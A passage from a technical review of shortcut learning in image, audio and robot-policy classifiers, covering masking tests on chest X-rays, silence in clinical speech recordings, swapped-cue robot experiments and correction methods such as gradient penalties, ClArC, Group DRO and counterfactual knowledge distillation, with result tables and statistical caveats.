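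Researchers can also test a suspicion about a model without examining its internals by hiding the core feature, as they did when they covered the lungs in COVID-19 X-rays. Training and testing a new model on the masked images shows whether the rest of the image predicts the label. Masking the images only at test time shows whether a model trained on complete images can still predict the label without the core feature.

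*Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* found that removing the lungs from the images barely changed accuracy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How intra-source imbalanced datasets impact the performance of deep learning*, added a control that helps explain why. They compared two datasets, each with equal numbers of positive and negative images. In Qata-COV19, the positives came from five sources and the negatives from seven others. In BIMCV, both came from a single image bank in Valencia. The scores below are AUCs, the probability that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

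| Dataset | Complete images | Lungs boxed out |
|---|---|---|
| Qata-COV19, one class per source | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| BIMCV, both classes from one source | 0.734 | 0.525 |

The Qata-COV19 model's near-perfect score was a bad sign. On BIMCV images, its AUC was 0.50, and in one run it classified every image as positive. Its training set included BIMCV's positive images but none of its negative ones, so the model had evidently learned to recognise the source. The BIMCV model had an AUC of 0.84 on Qata-COV19, but the two datasets share some positive images, which may have raised that figure.

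Joseph Janizek of the University of Washington, quoted in Healthcare in Europe, calls it "worst-case confounding" when all the positive cases come from one dataset and all the negative ones from another. This was common early in the pandemic because researchers had to assemble data quickly from whatever was available.

The problem also occurs with conditions other than COVID-19. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) applied both versions of the test to five chest conditions in PadChest, a large Spanish dataset. Networks trained and tested with a box over the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray. For all five conditions, networks trained on complete images did better on images without the lungs than on images showing only the lungs.

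The networks may still have used the lungs. Lungs cut out along their edges look unlike anything in the training data, which could lower the score by itself, and performance improved considerably when the cut-out was a rectangle. Hiding the lungs also doesn't always hide the disease. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, and an effusion is fluid around the lungs that may show outside the mask. Sourget and colleagues therefore also asked a radiology resident to read masked images.

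The same test was run on photographs of the eye, where glaucoma shows in the optic disc. Models trained and tested without the disc scored 0.58, or 0.44 when a box covered it, which is close to guessing. Models trained and tested on the disc alone scored 0.78. A model that uses the right feature should show this pattern, so the test does not find a fault in every model.

The reverse test, hiding everything except the lungs, can miss a spurious feature. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* applied this test to a dataset called COVIDxB8, and the networks' performance did not change. However, with BIMCV as the test set, their precision (the share of positive predictions that were correct) fell from at least 95% to between 61% and 63%. The paper attributes the remaining bias to overall contrast and noise, which are present in every part of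 an image, including the lungs.

Sometimes the cue a model relies on lies beside the disease in the image. A pneumothorax is air around a collapsed lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that classifiers did worse on two large datasets after the researchers excluded images with drains. This matters because a new system is needed for patients without a drain, since those with one have already been diagnosed.

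Another check is to test how well a model does with inputs that shouldn't be sufficient. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* describes a classic example from natural language inference, where a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Models given only the second sentence still clearly beat always giving the most common answer. Similarly, Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* notes that on medical questions about images, models trained on text alone have sometimes matched or beaten models trained with the images.

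ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* reports that AI systems that predicted molecular markers from cancer tissue images were just over 80% accurate. Tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record, gave about 75%. The image models may therefore have added much less than their accuracy suggests. Another test is to have a model predict something the input cannot contain. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which models predicted from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer. Nothing in a knee shows this, so the models must have used something else that correlated with it.

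#### Silence in clinical recordings

The medical version of this test also works for sound. *All I Hear is Noise* cites an earlier finding that a model could detect Alzheimer's disease in one well-known collection with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of the recordings. The study then checked five other collections for the same fault. The researchers used a speech detector to separate speech from silence, then trained the same kind of classifier on the first second of each recording, the full recording, or the silent parts joined together. No speaker appeared in both the training set and the test set. The scores below are weighted F1 scores for classifiers that used features from the speech network wav2vec 2.0.

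| Collection | What the classifier predicted | First second | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

*All I Hear is Noise* concludes that these datasets contain a lot of predictive information outside the speech. The evidence varies between datasets and seems strongest for TORGO, where models scored higher on silence than on speech. The most influential features there were measures of loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. But after the researchers made all recordings equally loud, the score on silence was still 0.92 with a second set of features, so loudness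 can't be the only cue.

The UCLASS result shows that silence can be used to identify where a recording was made. It is not direct evidence about diagnosis, because everyone in that collection stutters. In the depression data, about 76% of the participants were not depressed. Always answering "not depressed" would give a weighted F1 of roughly 0.66, so a score of 0.74 is not very impressive, with or without speech. In MDVR-KCL, silence was of little use with these features. In Neurovoz, nine out of ten recordings contain speech in the first second, so a good score on that second is not worrying.

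These were mostly tests of the first version, with a new classifier trained for each kind of input. They show that the silent parts of some recordings predict the label, but not how much a classifier trained on full recordings relies on those parts. The silent parts may also contain breathing, or quiet speech that the detector missed, some of which could be relevant to the illness.

### Crossing the cue with the task

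A more direct test keeps both features in the input but has them indicate different answers. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Listening Becomes Easier* with robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They always paired task A with visual cue A and task B with visual cue B in training, then swapped the cues at test time. A policy that follows instructions should carry out the written task, while one that relies on the cue will carry out the other task.

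The swapped cases were scored on success at the requested task and on the shortcut rate, the percentage of trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the cue. In the first experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up one of two bowls, and the cue was the camera's viewpoint.

| Policy | Success, familiar pairs | Success, swapped pairs | Shortcut rate, swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
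| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |

Three of the policies ignored the instruction almost completely, although their results on familiar pairs did not show it. SmolVLA also did badly, but it never went for the wrong bowl, so its failure had a different cause. Gerigk and colleagues could not have distinguished these failures from success rates alone. The same thing happened in a second simulator, where the cue was a brown or white background. SmolVLA succeeded in 98% of familiar cases and 5% of swapped ones, again with a shortcut rate of zero.

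In experiments on a real robot that had to put a cup on the left or right target, policies relied more on the cue when it was stronger. When only the cup's colour correlated with the side, SmolVLA succeeded in 77.5% of swapped trials and never followed the colour. When a blue towel in the background also marked one of the tasks, its success rate fell to 47.5% and its shortcut rate rose to 27.5%. For a variant of SmolVLA built on an older vision-language model, the shortcut rate rose from 17.5% to 100%. Both policies had learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine how much each relied on the cue.

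This design provides stronger evidence than hiding the core feature, because it shows which of two available features the model relies on. However, the experimenter has to know the cue beforehand and be able to create the swapped cases, which is simple with towels and cups but much harder with, say, the contrast of an X-ray machine.

### Edited images and probes

When staging isn't possible, researchers can edit existing images. A counterfactual image is a copy with only one feature changed, like the sports car with a copyright tag. If the prediction changes, the model depends on that feature, at least for that image.

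Cutting out a tag is easy, but removing a chest drain or adding a disease requires a generative model. Sourget and colleagues describe two methods that use diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. One changes only the area inside an automatically generated mask. The other also takes a text prompt and a second mask marking the area that must not change.

These methods work only if the edit changes the intended feature and nothing else. A generative model trained on biased data may have learned the same spurious correlation as the classifier. Shao and colleagues' digit models sometimes produced a different digit when given an unfamiliar colour, and a classifier should change its prediction for such an image. An edit can also leave traces that are invisible to a person but might affect a network's prediction. An unchanged prediction rules out reliance only on the feature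 someone thought to edit, and only over the range of edits they tried.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature, such as the hospital or the background, from a model's latent representation. If it succeeds, the representation contains information about the feature, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

Linear probes can detect a cue that a model no longer relies on. Gerigk and colleagues developed a training method that makes it harder to identify the task from the visual representation. After this training, π0's shortcut rate on the swapped bowls fell from 99% to zero, yet simple linear probes could still read the cue from the image representation. A researcher who relied on probes would have concluded that the training had failed.

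A probe can also fail to find information that is there. During the same training, a classifier attached to the visual representation dropped to chance because the representation was changing too fast for the classifier to adapt. Probes fitted after the representation had stopped changing detected the cue. A linear probe can also miss information that a more flexible one would find, so it can underestimate how much information leaks between parts of a representation that are supposed to be separate.

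To get closer to what a policy uses, Gerigk and colleagues measured the part of the network that produces the movements. For each familiar pair, they averaged its internal state over many examples. For a swapped case, they then compared its distance from two of these averages, the one with the same task and the one with the same cue:

action margin = (distance to same task − distance to same cue) / distance between the two averages

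A positive value means the internal state is closer to the one for the cue. Across 21 combinations of policy and viewpoint, the ranking by action margin closely matched the ranking by shortcut rate (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The method requires no robot movements but does require swapped inputs, so it also misses cues that nobody has thought of.

Blocking the connections from the image or the instruction to the part of the model that controls movement, one layer at a time, showed that the image pushed the internal state towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pulled it back in later layers. In the policies with high shortcut rates, the instruction corrected it only weakly or pushed it further towards the cue. A probe that only detected whether the cue was present would not have distinguished these policies from SmolVLA.

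### How many examples each group needs

Tests on groups or swapped cases need enough examples of the rare combinations. With two examples in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%. A model guessing at random will get both right a quarter of the time, and a model whose true accuracy is 90% will get at least one wrong 19% of the time.

For n independent examples and a true accuracy p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50%, this gives:

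| Examples in the group | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points |
| 25 | 10 points |
| 100 | 5 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points |

With 100 examples, a measured accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 40% to 60%. Halving this margin of error takes four times as many examples.

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is often low by chance. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in every group, and two of the groups have only two test examples each. The chance of at least one mistake among those four examples is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so the measured worst-group accuracy would be 50% or lower in about a third of such tests.

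A validation set drawn like the training data makes it hard to tell which feature a model relies on. In the pictures of squares, each small group makes up 1% of the data, so Delzer and Bender's 200 validation images contained about two from each. Getting 100 from each would take about 10,000 images. Overall accuracy on the 200 images doesn't help either. If accuracy in both small groups rose from 0 to 50%, overall accuracy would rise by only one point, which is about its standard error near 98%.

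The COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP shows the same effect with real data. Only 168 of the 2,720 negative training images, about 6%, came from GitHub. Kauffmann and colleagues tested it on a different mix, with 25 GitHub images among 70 negatives, and the overall false-positive rate was 14%. With the training mix, the same classifier would have had a rate of about 2.5%, and probably nobody would have looked further. The 40% rate on the GitHub images is imprecise because it comes from ten mistakes in 25 images. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60%, but even 20% is far above the rate on the NIH images, where the classifier made no mistakes in 45 images.

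If a validation set contains none of the rare combinations, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. In Qata-COV19, no source supplied both classes, so the model could score 0.998 on however many more images came from those sources. The missing cases have to come from elsewhere, such as a hospital that supplies both classes or an experiment that creates them. It then makes sense to collect equal numbers for each group instead of matching their natural frequencies.

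The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a 20% held-out set contains three of them. More recordings of those three would provide little evidence of how well the classifier does on another speaker.

The shortcut rate can also vary between training runs. Gerigk and colleagues trained each simulated policy three times from different random starting points. For one version of SmolVLA, the shortcut rate on the swapped bowls averaged 17%, with a standard deviation of 28 points between runs. On the real robot, they trained each policy once and ran 40 swapped trials. SmolVLA's shortcut rate there was 27.5% (11 trials), with a standard error of about 7 points. More trials would reduce that error but would not show how a second training run would have turned out.

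## Correcting a trained classifier with human feedback

Researchers who find that a classifier relies on a copyright tag could delete every picture with the tag and retrain the classifier. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that this also discards any other useful information in those pictures, which hurts most when data are scarce. Retraining may also require too much computation.

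Most corrections keep the model and the data and add information that the data lack. A person has to supply this information, because the training set alone cannot determine which feature the developer intended. The kind of information people supply limits what they can correct. In some methods they mark the pixels that should not matter, in others they label each image that contains the spurious feature, and in others they judge an edited image.

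### Marks on the input

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had people mark the irrelevant parts of an input, then penalised the model during training if small changes to those parts would change its output. Their loss is

L = − Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here p_nk is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. x_nd is one input, such as a single pixel, and A_nd is 1 if the person marked it as irrelevant. The first term is the ordinary loss, the middle term is new, and the last keeps the weights θ small.

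For a linear classifier with two classes, the penalty on one marked feature is w²(2p − 1)², where w is the feature's weight and p the predicted probability of either class. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking w, as intended, or by pushing p towards one half, which makes the model useless. The second effect is presumably why Ross and colleagues found that models did no better than guessing when λ₁ was too large.

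Researchers usually choose a setting like λ₁ by validation accuracy, but that fails when the validation data contain the same spurious feature. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference.

One test of the method used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in a random corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network trained on these images scored 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test. The same network scored 96% on the test when trained on digits without patches, and it matched that score on the patched images when the method was applied with the patches marked.

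People need to mark only some of the images. On a toy dataset where either of two rules gave the correct labels, the network always learned the same rule. Switching it to the other rule took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included marked images.

Ross and colleagues also tried a version for cases where nobody knows which inputs to mark as irrelevant. It trains a model, marks the inputs that most influenced that model as irrelevant, trains another, and repeats the process. A person then picks the model whose explanations make the most sense. On Decoy MNIST, one round recovered the baseline accuracy, but by the last round the models had in some cases begun to use the patches again.

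#### Putting the person in the loop

Someone who marks images without seeing what the model does with them will waste effort on images where nothing is wrong. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a loop called CAIPI:

1. A selection procedure picks an unlabelled example that would be informative, typically one the model is unsure about.
2. The person sees the example, the model's prediction and the parts of the input that contributed most to it.
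3. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label. If the prediction is right but rests on irrelevant parts, the person marks those parts.
4. For each marked part, the program makes several copies of the example with the same label, in which that part is random or comes from another example.
5. The program adds the copies to the training set, retrains the model and starts again.

The copies work with any classifier because the method does not use gradients. If a linear classifier gives the same score to two copies that differ only in the marked part, it must have zero weight along that difference. With enough such copies, the classifier no longer depends on the marked part.

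Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, compared the copies with the gradient penalty on pictures of clothing that had the same kind of grey patches. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one copy per training image, and 85% with either three copies per image or the gradient penalty. A program replaced the human annotator and marked exactly the right pixels every time.

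Teso and Kersting warn that explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training and may draw a human annotator's attention to the wrong things, so they suggest showing explanations only after some initial rounds.

#### Leaves on agar

Schramowski and colleagues also applied the gradient penalty to a plant research problem. They cut discs from sugar beet leaves, some from plants infected with the fungus *Cercospora beticola*, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths beyond visible light. A network trained to tell infected from healthy leaves reached 99% accuracy with the classes weighted equally, even though only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

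A network trained to recognise infected leaves performed suspiciously well. Clustered heatmaps showed that it relied on the agar, which reflected light differently under infected leaves, and mostly ignored their spots, even where they were visible. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers could mark it as irrelevant in every image. They penalised gradients in the marked regions at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels.

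Every test image contained the agar cue, so the background was replaced with either the average background or the average of whole images.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original hyperspectral images | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The four-point loss on the original images does not count against the correction, because the agar did predict the label in those images. The size of the gain is less certain, because it is 6 points with one replacement background and 32 with the other, and neither kind of background resembles anything in the training data.

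The correction was less successful on ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves. Accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but no penalty setting made the network ignore the background completely. The corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths that an ordinary camera does not record. Penalising a spurious feature helps less when the input contains little of the core feature to use instead.

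Schramowski and colleagues repaired a classifier of horse photographs in the same way. After they marked the copyright tag, the heatmaps no longer highlighted it, and accuracy across five classes fell from 78% to 73%.

In a separate study, 106 people watched a simulated classifier improve until it made no mistakes. Wrong explanations lowered their trust even though the predictions were right. The participants did not correct anything themselves, so the study is better evidence for showing people explanations than for using their feedback to repair the classifier.

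A clean heatmap after training is weak evidence that the repair worked. Anders and colleagues cite work in which researchers changed a model so that its heatmaps became arbitrary while its predictions stayed the same, and conclude that penalties on explanations are not guaranteed to work in general. Input gradients describe the model more directly, but only close to each training example. Suppose a classifier's output is flat for backgrounds near 10% brightness, flat again near 90%, and jumps at 50%. If all the training backgrounds lie near 10% or 90%, the penalty is almost zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on the background. Tests with changed backgrounds, like the ones on the leaves, can reveal this dependence.

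### Telling a model to ignore colour

Marks on pixels, like heatmaps, cannot separate two features that occupy the same pixels. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) show this with coloured digits in *Right for the Right Concept*. Their network scored 100% in training, where each digit had its own colour, and 23% on test images with different colours. A person cannot tell the network to ignore colour by marking pixels, because every pixel that shows the colour also shows the shape.

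To study the problem in richer images, Stammer and colleagues built CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-rendered scenes with several simple objects. The smaller version has three classes:

- Scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training and validation images and has a random colour in the test images.
- Scenes with a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in the training and validation images and may be rubber in the test images.
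- Scenes with a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no spurious feature.

Their answer was a model in two parts. The first part turns a picture into a table with one row per object and entries for properties such as shape, size, material and colour. The second part predicts the class from the table. The explanation is a score for each entry,

score_j = (z_j − b_j) × the average of ∂g/∂z_j on the straight line from b to z

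where z is the table, b is a table of zeros and g is the output of the second part. A person can now mark "grey" as irrelevant, in one image or in all of them, and training penalises the corresponding scores.

| Model and feedback | Three classes, validation | Three classes, test | Seven classes, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, none | 99.6% | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Image network, marks on the relevant objects | 99.7% | 70.8% | 89.3% |
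| Table-based model, none | 98.6% | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Table-based model, feedback on table entries | 100.0% | 91.3% | 95.0% |

Marks on the objects barely helped in the version with three classes, since the grey cube is the right object to look at. They helped in the larger version, which has seven classes, four of them with spurious features. The table-based model also showed Clever Hans behaviour until it received feedback, even though its properties were already separate, which made the correction possible.

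The feedback behind the last row came from a program that supplied the true class rules, which comes close to giving the model the answer. A second experiment used only the rule that grey should never matter. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but the average over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The other two classes must therefore have dropped from about 96% to 83% on average. The results also varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points after the correction.

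Producing the table also requires detailed labels. Stammer and colleagues trained the first part on scenes with labels for every object's properties, and few photographs or medical scans come with such labels. When they gave the second part perfect tables, feedback brought test accuracy close to 100%, so much of the error that remained with the model's own tables came from misreading the picture. Researchers can also give similar feedback on the latent variables of a generative model, but for an existing classifier, labelling only the spurious feature often takes less work.

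### Labels for the spurious feature

Suppose people have labelled each image q = 1 if it contains the spurious feature and q = 0 if it does not. Researchers can then look for the feature in the classifier's own latent representation. They split the network at some layer, so that the earlier layers turn an image into a representation a and the later layers turn a into the output f(a).

A concept direction is the direction in which a changes when the feature appears. Anders and colleagues obtained it by training a linear classifier to separate representations with and without the feature, and taking that classifier's weights. A newer version, which is less sensitive to noise, is

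v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

For a yes-or-no label, this is the mean representation of images with the feature minus the mean representation of images without it. Delzer and Bender found that this usually worked better.

The images used to estimate the background's direction should all come from one class. For example, each of the 1,000 pictures of squares could be represented by two numbers, the brightness of the square and the brightness of the background, with −1 for dark and +1 for bright. Across both classes, the pictures with a bright background contain 490 dark squares and 10 bright ones, so their mean square brightness is −0.96. For pictures with a dark background, it is +0.96. Subtracting the dark-background mean from the bright-background mean gives (−1.92, 2), a direction that mixes the square and the background almost equally. Within the class of dark squares, the same subtraction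 gives (0, 2), which is the background alone.

#### Projection and gradient penalty

Anders and colleagues called their family of corrections class artifact compensation, or ClArC. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts an extra layer that sets the spurious feature to the same value for every image:

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

Here v has length 1, I is the identity matrix and z is the mean representation of images without the feature. The first term removes the component of a along v, and the second replaces it with the value typical of images without the feature. If the spurious feature occurred in only one class, the old decision rule may already work on the projected representations. Otherwise the later layers need some further training. The earlier layers have to stay fixed, or training could move the feature to a direction that the projection doesn't cover.

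An augmentative version (A-ClArC) instead adds the spurious feature to every image, so that the feature no longer distinguishes the classes. This version always requires further training, because the old classifier would assign every image to the class associated with the feature.

Projection damages the core feature unless the core and spurious directions are nearly orthogonal. If u and v are unit vectors along the core and spurious directions, the fraction of the core signal left along u after projection is 1 − (u·v)². For u = (1, 0), all of the signal remains when v = (0, 1), but only 64% remains when v = (0.6, 0.8), even for images that never contained the spurious feature. The later layers can learn to compensate unless the two directions coincide, in which case projection deletes the core feature as well.

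Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the representation in place and trains the network to stop responding to it along v:

L = cross-entropy + λ × (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

This penalty resembles that of Ross and colleagues, but uses a concept direction instead of marked pixels. The vector m contains one number per class. Setting an entry to zero exempts that class, which helps when a feature is spurious for one class and legitimate for another. P-ClArC applies the same projection to all classes. Both methods work less well if v overlaps with the core direction, because the penalty then also discourages the network from using the core feature.

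#### Rebalancing and reweighting the groups

The same labels, combined with the class labels, define the groups, and two well-known methods use these groups without any concept direction. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), assumes that ordinary training already produces the core features but gives them too little weight in the final layer. The researcher assembles a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group and retrains only the final layer on it. The method is quick, but the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set.

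Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the whole network on the group that currently does worst:

minimise over θ the maximum over groups g of (average loss in g + C/√n_g)

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. In practice, each step uses all the groups but gives more weight to those with high losses so far. The term C/√n_g allows for the fact that small groups generalise worse. For a group of 8 images, it is seven times as large as for a group of 392. The method also requires strong regularisation or early stopping, because once a network has memorised the small groups, there is no worst group left to improve.

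### Verdicts on edited images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) requires no labels for the spurious feature, and the person doesn't have to know in advance what it is. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe these steps:

1. An image generator edits a training image as little as possible until the classifier changes its prediction.
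2. A teacher, who may be a human expert, compares the original with the edited image and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has, the classifier responded to the core feature, and the program discards the edited image.
4. If it has not, the program adds the edited image to the training set with the original label.
5. The program retrains the classifier on the enlarged set, and may repeat the whole procedure.

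Suppose a classifier relies on the background to tell whether a square is dark or bright. For a dark square on a bright background, the easiest way to change its prediction to "bright square" is to darken the background. The teacher sees that the square is still dark, so the edited image goes into the training set as a dark square on a dark background, which is one of the rare combinations. The images that fool the classifier therefore add examples to the groups that had too few. Unlike rebalancing, this works even when a group has no examples.

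Bender and colleagues use feedback accuracy instead of validation accuracy to decide when to stop. Feedback accuracy is the share of edited validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class changed, and it rises as the classifier comes to rely on the same feature as the teacher.

The teacher's judgement is what makes the method work. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with random verdicts on the squares, accuracy collapsed to chance. The method also depends heavily on the editing program. They compared four of them on three of their datasets, again with average group accuracy as the score:

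| Editing program | Tumour tissue | Smiling | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected classifier) | 55.3% | 51.4% | 51.1% |
| SCE | 78.7% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| FastDiME | 50.8% | 60.6% | 88.1% |
| DiME | 48.4% | 62.1% | 51.1% |
| ACE | 55.3% | 79.4% | 51.1% |

Only SCE, which Bender had helped to develop, worked on all three. It edits images through a diffusion model and computes the edits on a smoothed copy of the classifier, which makes it less likely to stop at tiny, meaningless changes that fool the classifier. It can also produce several edits of one image, each changing a different feature. Some of the other programs favoured features that cover few pixels, or failed to find an edit.

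### The methods compared on small datasets

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested five of these methods with very few examples of the rare combinations. Besides the squares and the photographs of blond and non-blond celebrities, they used three other datasets:

- Smiling: photographs of celebrities, with smiling as the task and the opacity of an added watermark as the spurious feature.
- Camelyon17: microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals whose images differ in colour.
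- Follicles: 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of development. The number of cell layers defines the stage, but more developed follicles also tend to be larger.

The experiments used two versions of every dataset except Follicles, which kept its natural imbalance. Each version had 1,000 images. The symmetric version split both classes 98 to 2, so each of the two small groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The asymmetric version split one class evenly and the other 98 to 2, which left one small group.

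Delzer and Bender used ordinary training to fit one ResNet-18 to each version, then applied every correction to that network. The table gives the average group accuracy and, after the slash, the worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. They supplied the true group labels to the methods that use them.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
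| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
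| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
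| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases, but the highest worst-group accuracy in only four. It was the only method that made a large difference to average group accuracy on the blond-hair task, where the spurious feature, gender, is a combination of many visual cues.

On the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, CFKD gained nothing on average, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited images and could not find the reason. As expected, some edits changed the cells and others changed the colour, but judging whether the edited tissue still shows a tumour requires a pathologist.

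Last-layer retraining looks weaker here than it probably is. Its designers recommend balanced data that the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender had no such data available, so they reused 32 training images, 8 from each group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the final layer hardly changed. On Follicles, the balanced set had 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and last-layer retraining came within about a point of CFKD. Group DRO may have been at a similar disadvantage, since it normally trains a network from the start.

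#### Who the teacher was

The teacher in these experiments was an "oracle", a second classifier that stood in for a human expert. Delzer and Bender had trained it on a version of the data with equal numbers in every group. Anyone who had such data could train the final classifier on it directly, without the correction. The results therefore show what CFKD can do if the expert is accurate and patient. With four edits for each of 1,000 training and validation images, a human expert would have to give 4,000 verdicts. Labelling the spurious feature in each image would take only 1,000 labels, but the expert would already have to know what the feature was.

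There is little evidence from human teachers. Bender and colleagues tested one human teacher on the squares, with a weaker correlation than in the main experiments. The human's feedback clearly improved the classifier, though less than the oracle's did. This experiment can't show how well a pathologist would judge edited tissue, because anybody can see whether a square is dark.

Delzer and Bender's paper, which they call a reproducibility study, is not an independent test of CFKD, because Bender is the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced the method and both wrote the 2025 paper with others. The CFKD scores for Follicles and for all four symmetric datasets are identical in the 2025 and 2026 papers, so the 2026 scores do not count as a second measurement.

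The scores for last-layer retraining changed between the two papers. On Follicles, the score rose from 73.3% to 82.7%, which cut CFKD's lead from 10.6 points to 1.2. On symmetric Camelyon17, it fell from 71.9% to 63.2%. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little. CFKD's lead of about 15 points on the symmetric squares is stronger evidence, but the squares are the simplest images in the study.

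Gains were smaller when the classifier started from a better representation. Bender and colleagues also built classifiers for symmetric Camelyon17 on UNI, a foundation model for pathology. With UNI frozen, average group accuracy was 70.6% without correction, 73.6% after last-layer retraining and 75.2% after CFKD.

### Finding the groups automatically

Outside such experiments, someone has to produce the group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to get them by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy, and got usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. The method worked well on the squares, because background brightness is simple and easy to see, but it failed on both blond hair versions.

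Even some of the usable labels were poor. On the symmetric Smiling data, only 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy put into one of the small groups belonged there. Clusters also formed around the wrong feature. In Camelyon17, a few images had a black bar across them, which stood out more than the colour difference between the hospitals. In the blond-hair data, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. These may be real spurious features that nobody had planned, but they didn't help correct the planned one.

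Calling this "automatic" is also an overstatement. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size, so Delzer and Bender had to draw the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings and network layers. They knew what they were looking for, and doubt that someone without that knowledge would have found the same groups.

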